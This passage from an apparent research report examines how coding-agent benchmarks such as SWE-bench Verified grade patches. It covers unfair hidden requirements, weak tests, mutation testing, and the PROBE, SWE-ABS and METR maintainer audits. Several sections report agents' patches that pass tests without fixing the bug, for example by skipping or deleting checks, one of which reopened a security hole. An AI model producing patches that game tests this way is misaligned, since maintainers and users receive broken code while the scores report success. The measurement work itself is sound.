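Some of these cases are arguably not flaws. Working programmers rarely get complete instructions, so they read the surrounding code to see how the project handles errors and names its functions, and do the same. A benchmark that spelled everything out would not test this skill, and an agent that missed an obvious convention would get credit for work that a maintainer might reject.

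*Relic* (2026) usefully distinguishes hiding a test case from hiding a requirement. If the description requires correct handling of all valid JSON files (a common data format), it is fair to test the agent on a JSON file it has never seen. It isn't fair to test for YAML when the description mentions only JSON and CSV, another format. It is also unfair to request an error log and then accept only one wording that the description doesn't give.

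A task description can omit a requirement that the tests check, as long as the agent can find it elsewhere. The rules for building *GameLogicBench* (2026) allow tasks that an agent can solve only by reading the repository, but forbid scoring criteria that only the task's author knows. Similarly, when OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it gave its investigating agents access to each repository so that they could separate real omissions from ambiguities that nearby code resolves.

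But nearby code may support several choices. *BackendForge* (2026) therefore uses a stricter rule for new tests, rejecting any that require behaviour "not uniquely supported" by the material the agent can see. Aggarwal and Hu turn the same idea into a thought experiment. Several competent developers who work in the repository each write a correct fix after reading the description, without seeing the tests or the original fix. The question is whether all of their fixes would pass. Only reasonable fixes count, so the tests aren't shown to be unfair if they reject a patch that handles the user's literal example but leaves the same bug in closely related inputs.

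Under these rules, a requirement is a fair inference if the description and the code lead a competent developer to it and leave no other reasonable choice, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

| What the tests require | What the agent can find out | Inference or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Astropy recognises `no` as well as `NO` | The user wrote that the format ignores case, and the comparison with `NO` is in the same file | Inference, though reviewers could disagree |
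| Pyreverse has a function called `get_annotation` | Diagrams should show type hints | Guess |
| `nthroot_mod` works for composite moduli | The function misses a zero root, with a prime modulus as the example | Guess |
| The date field returns `0-0-0` | The field returns the submitted values for other invalid dates | Guess, and the existing convention leads to the wrong answer |
| A table-of-contents entry starts with two spaces | The description's example starts with one | Neither, because the description is wrong |

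The date field is the best answer to the objection, because an agent fails the test by reading the code and following its conventions, which is the skill in question.

Some cases remain hard to classify. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a task from the DeepSWE benchmark in which a program has to write its output to a file that the user names, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The program must split this text at the colon to find the path, and only at the first colon if the path itself contains one. The reference solution does this, but many agents' patches don't. Yao and colleagues blame the description because it never makes the requirement clear. A strict reviewer could reply that many systems allow colons in file names and that a careful programmer would have thought of this.

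Evaluators can also test whether a description contains enough information. Dan and colleagues gave each changed description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and kept the change only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a competent person can succeed using only the description and the code, though another competent person might make a different choice and fail.

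Aggarwal and Hu's criterion is more demanding. They count a task as flawed if its tests would reject at least one reasonable fix, even if most developers would make the choice that the tests require. They asked two language models to apply this criterion to tasks that human reviewers had cleared and that nearly all leading agents solved. Both models flagged four of the 94 tasks in the final check, for reasons such as a required exact error message or a fixed list order. These flags may well be right, but they hardly affect the scores, because a test adds to the false rejection rate, β, only if agents write the correct patches that it would reject.

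For correcting a score, what agents do matters more than what a developer could do. But agreement between agents doesn't prove that a requirement is fair, because they may all have learned the expected answer from the same public code.

### Changing the description or the tests

Adding the missing information to the description is often easy. Dan and colleagues' engineers followed the rule that the description must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. Most repairs for unstated requirements were short additions that gave an exact value, message, order or function signature (a function's name and inputs). Where a test checked how the reference patch happened to be written, the engineers discarded the task, since a fair description would have given away the solution.

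Other benchmarks include this information from the start. Each task in *FeatureArc* (2026) comes with a contract that lists the names, signatures, constants and error messages the agent needs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) derives its descriptions from the tests, under instructions to name the public functions that the tests import and to describe behaviour and edge cases but not implementation. A later review still rewrote 22.7% of the descriptions.

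The alternative is to leave the description alone and loosen the tests. Aggarwal and Hu tried this on 108 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that both of their language models had flagged. The two had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, remove from the tests only the requirements that the description left open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code and accept the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original fail-to-pass tests but had broken none of the regression tests, and 61% passed the loosened tests.

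That figure is an upper bound on the share of these patches that the original tests wrongly rejected, because looser tests also let more wrong patches through. To see how much this mattered, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests for these tasks, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The difference between 61% and 29% is strong evidence that the flagged tests reject correct work, though the two steps are not independent because the same model served as one of the judges and loosened the tests.

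One of the loosened tests is too permissive. It accepts any absolute file path that contains the name pylint, so a correct patch now passes, but so would a patch that returned the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`.

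## Tests that accept wrong patches

The loosened pylint test accepts a wrong path because it checks only part of the answer. Developers' tests for their own projects often have the same weakness. Researchers in automatic program repair, who build software that fixes bugs, encountered this problem years before anyone tested coding agents.

### The precedent in program repair

GenProg, a leading repair system of the early 2010s, changes a faulty program, runs the project's tests on each new version and keeps a version that passes. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues rechecked the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct only if it fixed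 the bug. Of GenProg's 414 reported patches, 110 were plausible and five were correct, and those five fixed two of the 105 bugs.

Most of the patches therefore hadn't even produced the outputs that the tests were supposed to require. They passed because of faults in the test scripts and the harness. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. For PHP, a programming language, the harness used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script itself, so a bad patch could crash the script. The harness read only part of the script's exit code (the number a program returns when it stops), and a crash could leave that part at zero, which counted as success.

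Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting a line. One libtiff bug was in a check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the memory set aside for it. The tests included a case where the check was triggered by mistake, but none where it was needed. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it found plausible patches for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18.

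These results may not carry over to coding agents. GenProg kept searching until a patch passed the tests, so it tended to find any gaps in them, whereas an agent on SWE-bench never sees the hidden tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give this as a reason to study coding agents separately.

But agents do revise their work against tests they can see. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which models revised patches to pass tests that another program had generated. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches passing the generated tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose only from 179 to 187.

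### How a wrong patch passes

The simplest gap is an input that no test covers. In a task from seaborn, a plotting library, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in two lists, x and y. The original test has values missing from both. One agent's patch removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. The patch passes the test but fails when values are missing only from x. *UTBoost* exposed the mistake by adding a test for that case.

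A patch can also pass without a needed change to code that the tests never reach. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, where a change to `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page, requires another change in `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links. The tests check only `escape()`, so a patch that leaves `urlize()` unchanged passes. Yu and colleagues call this a coverage gap and distinguish it from a "semantic blind spot", where a test accepts behaviour that is only superficially correct.

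Some patches remove the symptom and leave the cause in place. A SymPy user tried to create the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off and got an error for using imaginary coordinates, although both are real. SymPy checks each coordinate's imaginary part, but with evaluation off it leaves the calculation unfinished, and Python treats the unfinished expression as nonzero. The reference patch makes the check test properly for zero. An agent called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the false error and passes the tests, but SymPy now accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary. GenProg similarly removed a check from libtiff that had been triggered by mistake.

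Newer models make this kind of mistake too. *PatchBench* (2026) tests how well agents repair security vulnerabilities, and its grading includes a check that the patched program still behaves as expected on harmless inputs. Removing the part of that check that examines the program's output raises the agents' solved rates by 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points, with a 9.4-point increase for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, running in the OpenHands agent software.

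Sometimes the project already has a test that would catch the mistake, but the benchmark doesn't run it. SWE-bench runs only the test files the original pull request changed. One Django task required Django to store session data in an older format under a certain setting. CodeStory's patch passed, although it failed an existing test of the function that reads the older format. That test is in a file the pull request didn't change.

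Wang and colleagues measured how often SWE-bench Verified accepts wrong patches. They took 877 accepted patches written by three agents and ran every available test file in each repository, ignoring tests of formatting rules and tests that gave unstable results. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. Counting them as failures lowers the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

The harness can also misread the results of tests it does run. SWE-bench extracts these results from the log that the testing software prints. Django's log sometimes puts a test's name on one line and its description on the next, and the benchmark's log parser mistook the description for the name. The benchmark's makers used the same kind of parser to list the tests a patch must pass, so some tests were left off and a patch could break them without penalty. *UTBoost* corrected the lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench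 Verified. Regrading with the corrected lists showed that 79 accepted patches were wrong.

### Comparing accepted patches with the reference

Existing tests can't reveal a mistake that no developer thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a program that searches for differences in behaviour between an accepted patch and the reference patch. It works in three steps:

1. PatchDiff runs the developers' tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
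2. For up to ten of those functions, it shows both patches to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 accepted patches, or 30%. All the developers' tests together had missed 215 of these.

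A patch can differ without being wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and could not judge the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and six fixed it only for some inputs. The other five contained harmful extra changes or coding errors.

If the same share of all 260 patches is wrong, about 74 of them are. Another 23 patches outside the 260 failed the developers' tests, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the accepted patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that these errors inflate the agents' scores by about six points on average. The 11% figure depends heavily on the 51 undecided cases, and counting all of them as wrong would raise it to 31%. Some of the 594 patches that passed both checks may also be wrong.

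These figures are shares of accepted patches, whereas the false acceptance rate, α, is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. The three agents attempted 500 tasks each and failed 623 of the 1,500 attempts. If every failed attempt was really wrong, the tests accepted about 97 of 720 wrong patches, so α was about 13.5%. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, α would be about 30%. It would also be higher if the tests rejected some correct patches, because there would be fewer wrong patches.

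### Adding tests to the benchmark

PatchDiff looks for flaws in one patch at a time, while *UTBoost* writes new tests for each task, which can also grade later submissions. It gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and relevant parts of the codebase. The model selects where to add tests and writes them, for about $1.60 per task. *UTBoost* then runs the new tests on the reference patch and on the patches the benchmark accepted. If the results differ, two researchers check whether the original tests missed something.

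| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks found to have weak tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Accepted patches for those tasks that the new tests reject | 170 of 599 (28%) | 92 of 584 (16%) |
| Accepted patches overturned across the whole leaderboard | 176 of about 3,450 (5%) | 169 of about 7,500 (2%) |

The shares in the middle row apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests. The researchers found these tasks by looking for accepted patches that behaved differently from the reference, so a high rate of wrong patches is expected. Applying 28% or 16% to the whole benchmark would greatly exaggerate the problem.

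The bottom row covers every task and includes the corrections to the log reader. These changes lower the average score by about 1.3 points on Lite and 0.75 points on Verified. The top score on Verified falls from 55.0% to 53.6%.

However, the whole-leaderboard figures are probably too low. Both studies include OpenHands, which scored 53.0% on Verified. *UTBoost* lowered that score to 51.8%, but Wang and colleagues lowered it to 49.2% just by running tests that the projects already had. One likely reason is that *UTBoost* bases its tests on the issue, while many wrong patches fix the issue but break something else.

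A manual check of older patches came closer to Wang and colleagues' estimate. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches that GPT-4 had written with the SWE-agent software and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests.

### Asking maintainers

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, applied a stricter standard by asking four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, whether they would merge the patches (METR, 2026). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, and asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests.

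The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 points below their benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of passing patches, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

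The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements behind the 68% baseline were probably about finishing touches rather than signs that their decisions were too inconsistent to be useful. When METR applied the looser 80% standard to the models' patches, it again found scores of about half the benchmark's figure.

The comparison still puts the models at a disadvantage, because human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, while each model had only one attempt. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. Models released since then may also do better.

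The gap widens when METR converts the results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes when tests grade its patches, but only about eight minutes when maintainers do. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of durations, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon.

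METR also looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found valid ones for only one task. The sample is small and not random. The review also measures the share of failed patches that were correct, which differs from β, the share of correct patches that fail.

### What counts as a wrong patch

The share of accepted patches that fall short on SWE-bench Verified ranges from 2% to roughly half, depending mainly on the standard.

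| Standard | Accepted patches that fall short |
|---|---|
| *UTBoost*'s new tests and corrected log reader | 2% |
| All the project's existing tests | 8% |
| Existing tests plus inspection of a sample, by Wang and colleagues | About 11% |
| Same behaviour as the reference in PatchDiff's tests | 30% |
| A maintainer would merge the patch | Roughly half, after METR's adjustment |

Requiring a patch to behave exactly like the reference patch is too strict. Of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct, two differed from the reference only because it included a change unrelated to the issue. The other two differed only on invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour. Similarly, on Defects4J, a benchmark of Java bugs, Wu and colleagues found that generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that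 ten of the 16 were wrong and six were correct.

Many of the undecided cases come from incomplete task descriptions. In one task from Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure to a file caused a crash because the figure was linked to a canvas that Python couldn't save. CodeStory's patch drops the link when saving and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded, which is a common solution. With the reference patch, the canvas is available after loading. The issue doesn't specify which behaviour the user wanted, so nobody can tell from it whether CodeStory's patch is wrong. Adding a test that requires the canvas could prevent a wrong patch from being accepted, but it could also reject a correct one.

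Even experienced reviewers often disagree. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches from repair systems. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 patches (62%).

Maintainers may refuse to merge code that works. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found, on 18 tasks from two large projects, that agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it was. The reasons included missing tests, formatting problems and poor code quality.

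*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that grades whether code is fit to merge. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line and printed the others directly to the same place. The user sees the same output, but the patch fails because a later change to the function could separate the lines. A maintainer may have good reason to reject the patch for this.

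In everyday development, a rejected pull request is even weaker evidence about the quality of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi et al., 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents. Only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. METR's study avoids much of this problem because its maintainers reviewed every patch and had to give a reason for each rejection.

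The most useful standard for estimating α is whether a patch does what the issue asks without breaking anything else. By that standard, partial fixes and damage to other features are errors, but poor style isn't. Wang and colleagues' figure of 11% comes closest to measuring errors this way, although it covers only three agents from around the end of 2024. Style may matter more on long projects, where an agent has to build on its own earlier code.

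## Using mutation testing to measure how much tests catch

Wang and colleagues needed patches that agents had already submitted to estimate how many wrong patches SWE-bench Verified accepts. Mutation testing can measure a test suite before any agent has tried the task. A tester puts small faults into a correct program and counts how many of them cause a test to fail.

### How it works

1. The tester starts with a program that passes all its tests.
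2. A tool makes a copy with one small fault, for example by replacing `>=` with `>` or deleting a line. The copy is called a mutant.
3. The tool runs the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have detected (or "killed") the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives.
4. The tool repeats this for many different faults.
5. The tester sets aside equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program.
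6. The mutation score is the number of detected mutants divided by the number that remain after step 5.

Suppose a shop charges $5 for delivery, but nothing for orders of $50 or more:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

One test checks that delivery is free for an $80 order, and another checks that it costs $5 for a $20 order. Together, they run every line. If all prices are in whole dollars, four possible mutants fare as follows.

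| Mutant | Fee for $80 | Fee for $20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total < 50` instead of `total >= 50` | $5 | $0 | Detected |
| `return 1` instead of `return 0` | $1 | $5 | Detected |
| `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50` | $0 | $5 | Survives |
| `total > 49` instead of `total >= 50` | $0 | $5 | Equivalent |

The tests detect two of the three mutants that count, so the mutation score is 67%. The surviving mutant wrongly charges for an order of exactly $50, and a third test at that price would detect it. Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, was already 100% with the first two tests, because it doesn't measure whether a test would detect a mistake in those lines.

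Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, complicate the score because no test can catch them. *Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Changing its comparison from `a < b` to `a <= b` has no effect, because the function returns the same value either way when the numbers are equal. A very similar edit to the delivery function was a real fault. No program can always tell equivalent mutants from real faults, so people have to judge them by hand or accept some error in the score.

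### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

Catching artificial faults is useful only if the same tests catch real ones. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones, which they called the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues also assume that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to it. Coding agents don't always fit this assumption, because an agent that misunderstands an issue can write tidy code that is far from correct.

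Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined the coupling effect using 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they started with the project's tests except the one that exposes the bug, then added that test. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the added test should also detect some mutants that the other tests missed. It did so for 73% of the bugs.

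Part of this result reflects coverage. When the added test ran lines that no other test had run, it detected more mutants in 94% of cases. When it ran no new lines, it did so in 59% of cases, and it detected only two extra mutants on average.

The mutants failed to represent 95 of the bugs. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools could represent 32 of these, but they saw no suitable small change for the other 63, about one in six of all the bugs studied. Most of the 63 were due to a wrong algorithm. In another case, a program multiplied two numbers to check whether either was zero, but the product can come out as zero when neither number is, because computers store numbers with limited size and precision.

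Just and colleagues also compared thousands of automatically generated test suites. Those with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real bug, and in four of the five programs mutation score predicted detection better than coverage did. But larger suites tend to detect both more mutants and more real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, therefore compared suites of equal size, using 231 Java bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. The correlation between mutation score and bug detection fell from mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, without this control for size, to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

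For most of the bugs, however, the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores detected the bug significantly more often than random suites of the same size. Papadakis and colleagues conclude that mutants give good guidance for improving tests, although the overall correlation is weak. They also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behave much like the real bug, which helps explain how both can be true. So for someone repairing a benchmark, a surviving mutant that points to a missing test is more useful than the score.

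### Faulty versions of the reference patch

In a coding benchmark, the correct program is the repository with the reference patch applied. *Probe to Generate* presents PROBE, a method that makes mutants (which the paper calls program variants) by changing only the code in and around that patch. PROBE makes some mutants by applying 32 standard edits, such as reversing a condition or skipping a loop. For others, it gives GPT-5 mini the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and asks for slightly wrong versions that are likely to pass those tests.

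The standard edits produced a surviving mutant in 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the language model produced one in 380. Altogether, the tests for 385 tasks (77%) accepted at least one mutant.

In the Django task django-11276, a change to `escape()` also requires a change to `urlize()`, but the original tests check only `escape()`. One mutant alters the part of the reference patch that updates `urlize()`, so it passes those tests. PROBE shows this surviving mutant to the model, which writes a test that sends text through both functions and checks the final web address. The reference patch passes the new test, but the mutant fails it, as does a patch by the agent Trae that changed only `escape()`.

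The 77% figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. A task counts if a single mutant survives, and the model that wrote the mutants could see the hidden tests, which agents can't. Some surviving mutants may also be equivalent to the reference patch, because automatic filters screened them. The figure shows that most of the test suites have a gap, but it doesn't measure how often agents' incorrect patches pass because of it.

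The researchers examined surviving mutants from 77 tasks to find out what the tests lacked. In 56% of the tasks, the tests tried too few inputs. In 20%, they left out a code path that the patch had changed, and in 17%, they checked the result too loosely. In another 8%, they ignored the environment in which the program runs, such as a password already stored on the computer.

### Adding tests that reject the mutants

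PROBE keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it and at least one surviving mutant fails it. PROBE also rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. It drops any test that a rewritten version fails, because that test depends on how the patch is written. PROBE then uses a language model to look for other tests tied to the implementation. These checks removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. For the other 174 tasks with a surviving mutant, PROBE produced no usable test.

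The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The researchers inspected 66 of the newly rejected patches and found at most one questionable rejection.

They also ran *UTBoost*, the earlier method for adding tests, on the same patches with the same language model. PROBE rejected 329 patches and *UTBoost* rejected 129, with only 14 in common. This small overlap suggests that each method misses many of the wrong patches the other finds. Together the two methods rejected 444 of about 3,850 accepted patches, or 11.5%. This is close to Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% for a different set of agents, although nobody checked all 444 by hand.

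Yu and colleagues take a similar approach in SWE-ABS, but with a stronger model, GPT-5, and two stages.

The first stage increases test coverage. The model writes tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then checks whether the new tests require details that the issue doesn't, such as exact error messages or a fixed order of results. Next, a program traces which lines affect the patched code or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

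Running a line isn't enough to test it, as the delivery example shows, so the second stage uses mutants. The model writes up to two versions of the reference patch that pass the original tests but are meant to be subtly wrong. Three language models then vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference. If a wrong version also passes the first-stage tests, the model adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

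For the Astropy task about QDP files, the model wrote a mutant that accepts `NO` and `no` as markers for a missing value, but not `No`. The mutant passes all the original tests. A test for `No` is fair because QDP ignores case. In a Matplotlib task, the model described a fault to introduce, but its code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. The vote is meant to identify equivalent mutants like this one, and it agreed with human judgments on 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

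The SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents, or 20%. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved into first. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

PROBE and SWE-ABS both find that scores are too high, but their estimates of the inflation differ greatly. The table shows the SWE-bench Verified scores of five agents that both studies regraded.

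| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

SWE-ABS probably both found more of the real gaps and produced tests that reject more correct patches. It strengthened the tests for more tasks, but it also had more trouble with overly strict tests.

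Mutants account for a minority of the drop in scores under SWE-ABS, and much of it came from asking a capable model to write more tests. GPT-5's first set of tests lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Covering the missing lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and using mutants increased it to 14.6.

### When stronger tests reject correct patches

A patch still has to pass the original tests, so additional tests can only turn passes into failures. They can lower α, but they can't lower β and may raise it.

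Yu and colleagues illustrate the risk with astropy-13033, in which removing a required column from a table produces a misleading error message. The model's first test required an exact sentence. After the review, the test checks only for the column names and a few phrases, such as "expected" and "first column". The looser test is better, but it might still reject a reasonable fix that rewrites the message to say that a required column is missing. That fix would fail anyway, because SWE-ABS keeps the project's own test, which requires an exact sentence.

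Even after both stages, a manual check of all 500 tasks found overly strict new tests in 53. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests by hand before calculating the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks instead reduces the average drop from 14.6 to 11.2 points. Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this can't be used as β, which is a share of correct patches rather than tasks. The effect on β depends on how many correct patches the overly strict tests would have rejected and whether the manual check missed any bad tests.

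Mutation testing can't show that a task description leaves out a requirement, because it treats the reference patch as the definition of correct behaviour. An unfair test can raise the mutation score. For example, the Django test that requires `0-0-0` for an enormous date would count as detecting a mutant that follows the project's convention and returns the date as the user typed it. A mutant that renamed `get_annotation` in the Pylint patch would also count as detected. An evaluator who relied on mutation scores alone would rate both tests as strong.

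### Why a mutation score does not give α

A test suite that detects 80% of mutants would accept 20% of wrong patches only if agents made the same mistakes as the mutation tool, in the same proportions.

Standard mutants don't seem to resemble most of the errors that tests miss. Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Logic errors made up 47% and incomplete fixes 35%. Boundary errors, like the one in the delivery example, and off-by-one errors together made up only 7%, although standard mutants imitate these especially well. In the study by Just and colleagues, the real bugs that standard mutants represented worst were also mostly logic errors, in the form of wrong algorithms.

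A test suite also has one mutation score for a given set of mutants, but a different α for each model. Yu and colleagues regraded a group of models that worked only through a command line, which makes a rough comparison possible. The last column below assumes that every patch rejected by either the original tests or the SWE-ABS tests was wrong.

| Model | Original score | SWE-ABS score | Share of passes that were wrong | Implied α of the original tests |
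|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

A pass from the weakest model is the least trustworthy, as Stroebl and colleagues also found on simpler benchmarks. But the original tests accept a far larger share of the strongest model's wrong patches. This is probably because a strong model's wrong patches are often nearly correct, while a weak model's tend not to work at all.

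Overly strict new tests could explain part of this pattern, since they would wrongly reject patches mainly from the model that writes the most correct ones, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. About 71 of Claude 4.5 Opus's 82 newly rejected patches would have to be correct to bring its α down to GPT-4o's 8%.

An α measured on an old model could therefore be much too low for a new one. Mutation scores don't solve this problem, because the mutants most relevant to a strong model are almost-correct programs that resemble its own mistakes, and a mutation tool can't predict how common each one will be.

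### Can models write the missing tests?

PROBE and SWE-ABS both depend on language models to find gaps and fill them. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how well coding agents write whole test suites. Agents received detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line programs, but not the programs themselves, and had to write a complete set of tests for each.

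Each program comes with a reference test suite and an average of 74 mutants. To make a mutant, a coding agent picks one requirement and changes the program so that a particular reference test fails. Another step then refines the fault so that it affects as few other tests as possible. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one reference test detects the fault.

Egashira and colleagues counted a test as valid if the original program passed it and calculated the mutation score using only valid tests. They also asked the agents to write each program from its specification and ran the reference tests on the result.

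| Model | Mutation score of its tests | Valid tests | Reference tests its own programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The gap between the first and last columns exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the two percentages measure different things. Most mutants fail only one reference test out of hundreds, so a suite can check nearly everything a program does and still miss many mutants. The researchers acknowledge that their mutants may not match the mix of faults in real software.

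But many of the omissions were basic. A code-search tool is specified to let users search several files at once, and one mutant ignores every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong command-line shell. Claude Opus 5 requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and contained some command names.

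GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%, when it could also run the original program, so the agents weren't missing mutants simply because they were confused about what the programs should do. More computation helped, raising the same model's score from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at its highest. Combining test suites helped less, and those from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together still missed 41% of the mutants.

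Adding tests to an existing benchmark is easier. The model has the reference patch, the change is usually small, and a surviving mutant shows what the tests missed. The model can also run its new test to check that the reference patch passes and the mutant fails. The results of PROBE and SWE-ABS suggest that models are already useful for this. They are much less reliable at noticing gaps that nobody has pointed out, so a benchmark improved with either method probably still accepts some wrong patches.

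Tests written by models also need to be checked against a correct program. About 4% of Claude Opus 5's tests were invalid. At that rate, a suite of 600 would contain roughly 24 invalid tests, and a single one is enough to fail a correct solution. Running the suite on the reference program exposes these tests, but not those that pass on the reference program and would fail on a different correct program.

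The specifications in *TestSuiteBench* are also far more detailed than a typical GitHub issue, with a median length of about 5,600 words. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. The model wrote 40% fewer tests, and a smaller share of them were valid, because the documentation left out much of what the programs were supposed to do.

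## What human and machine audits of the benchmarks found

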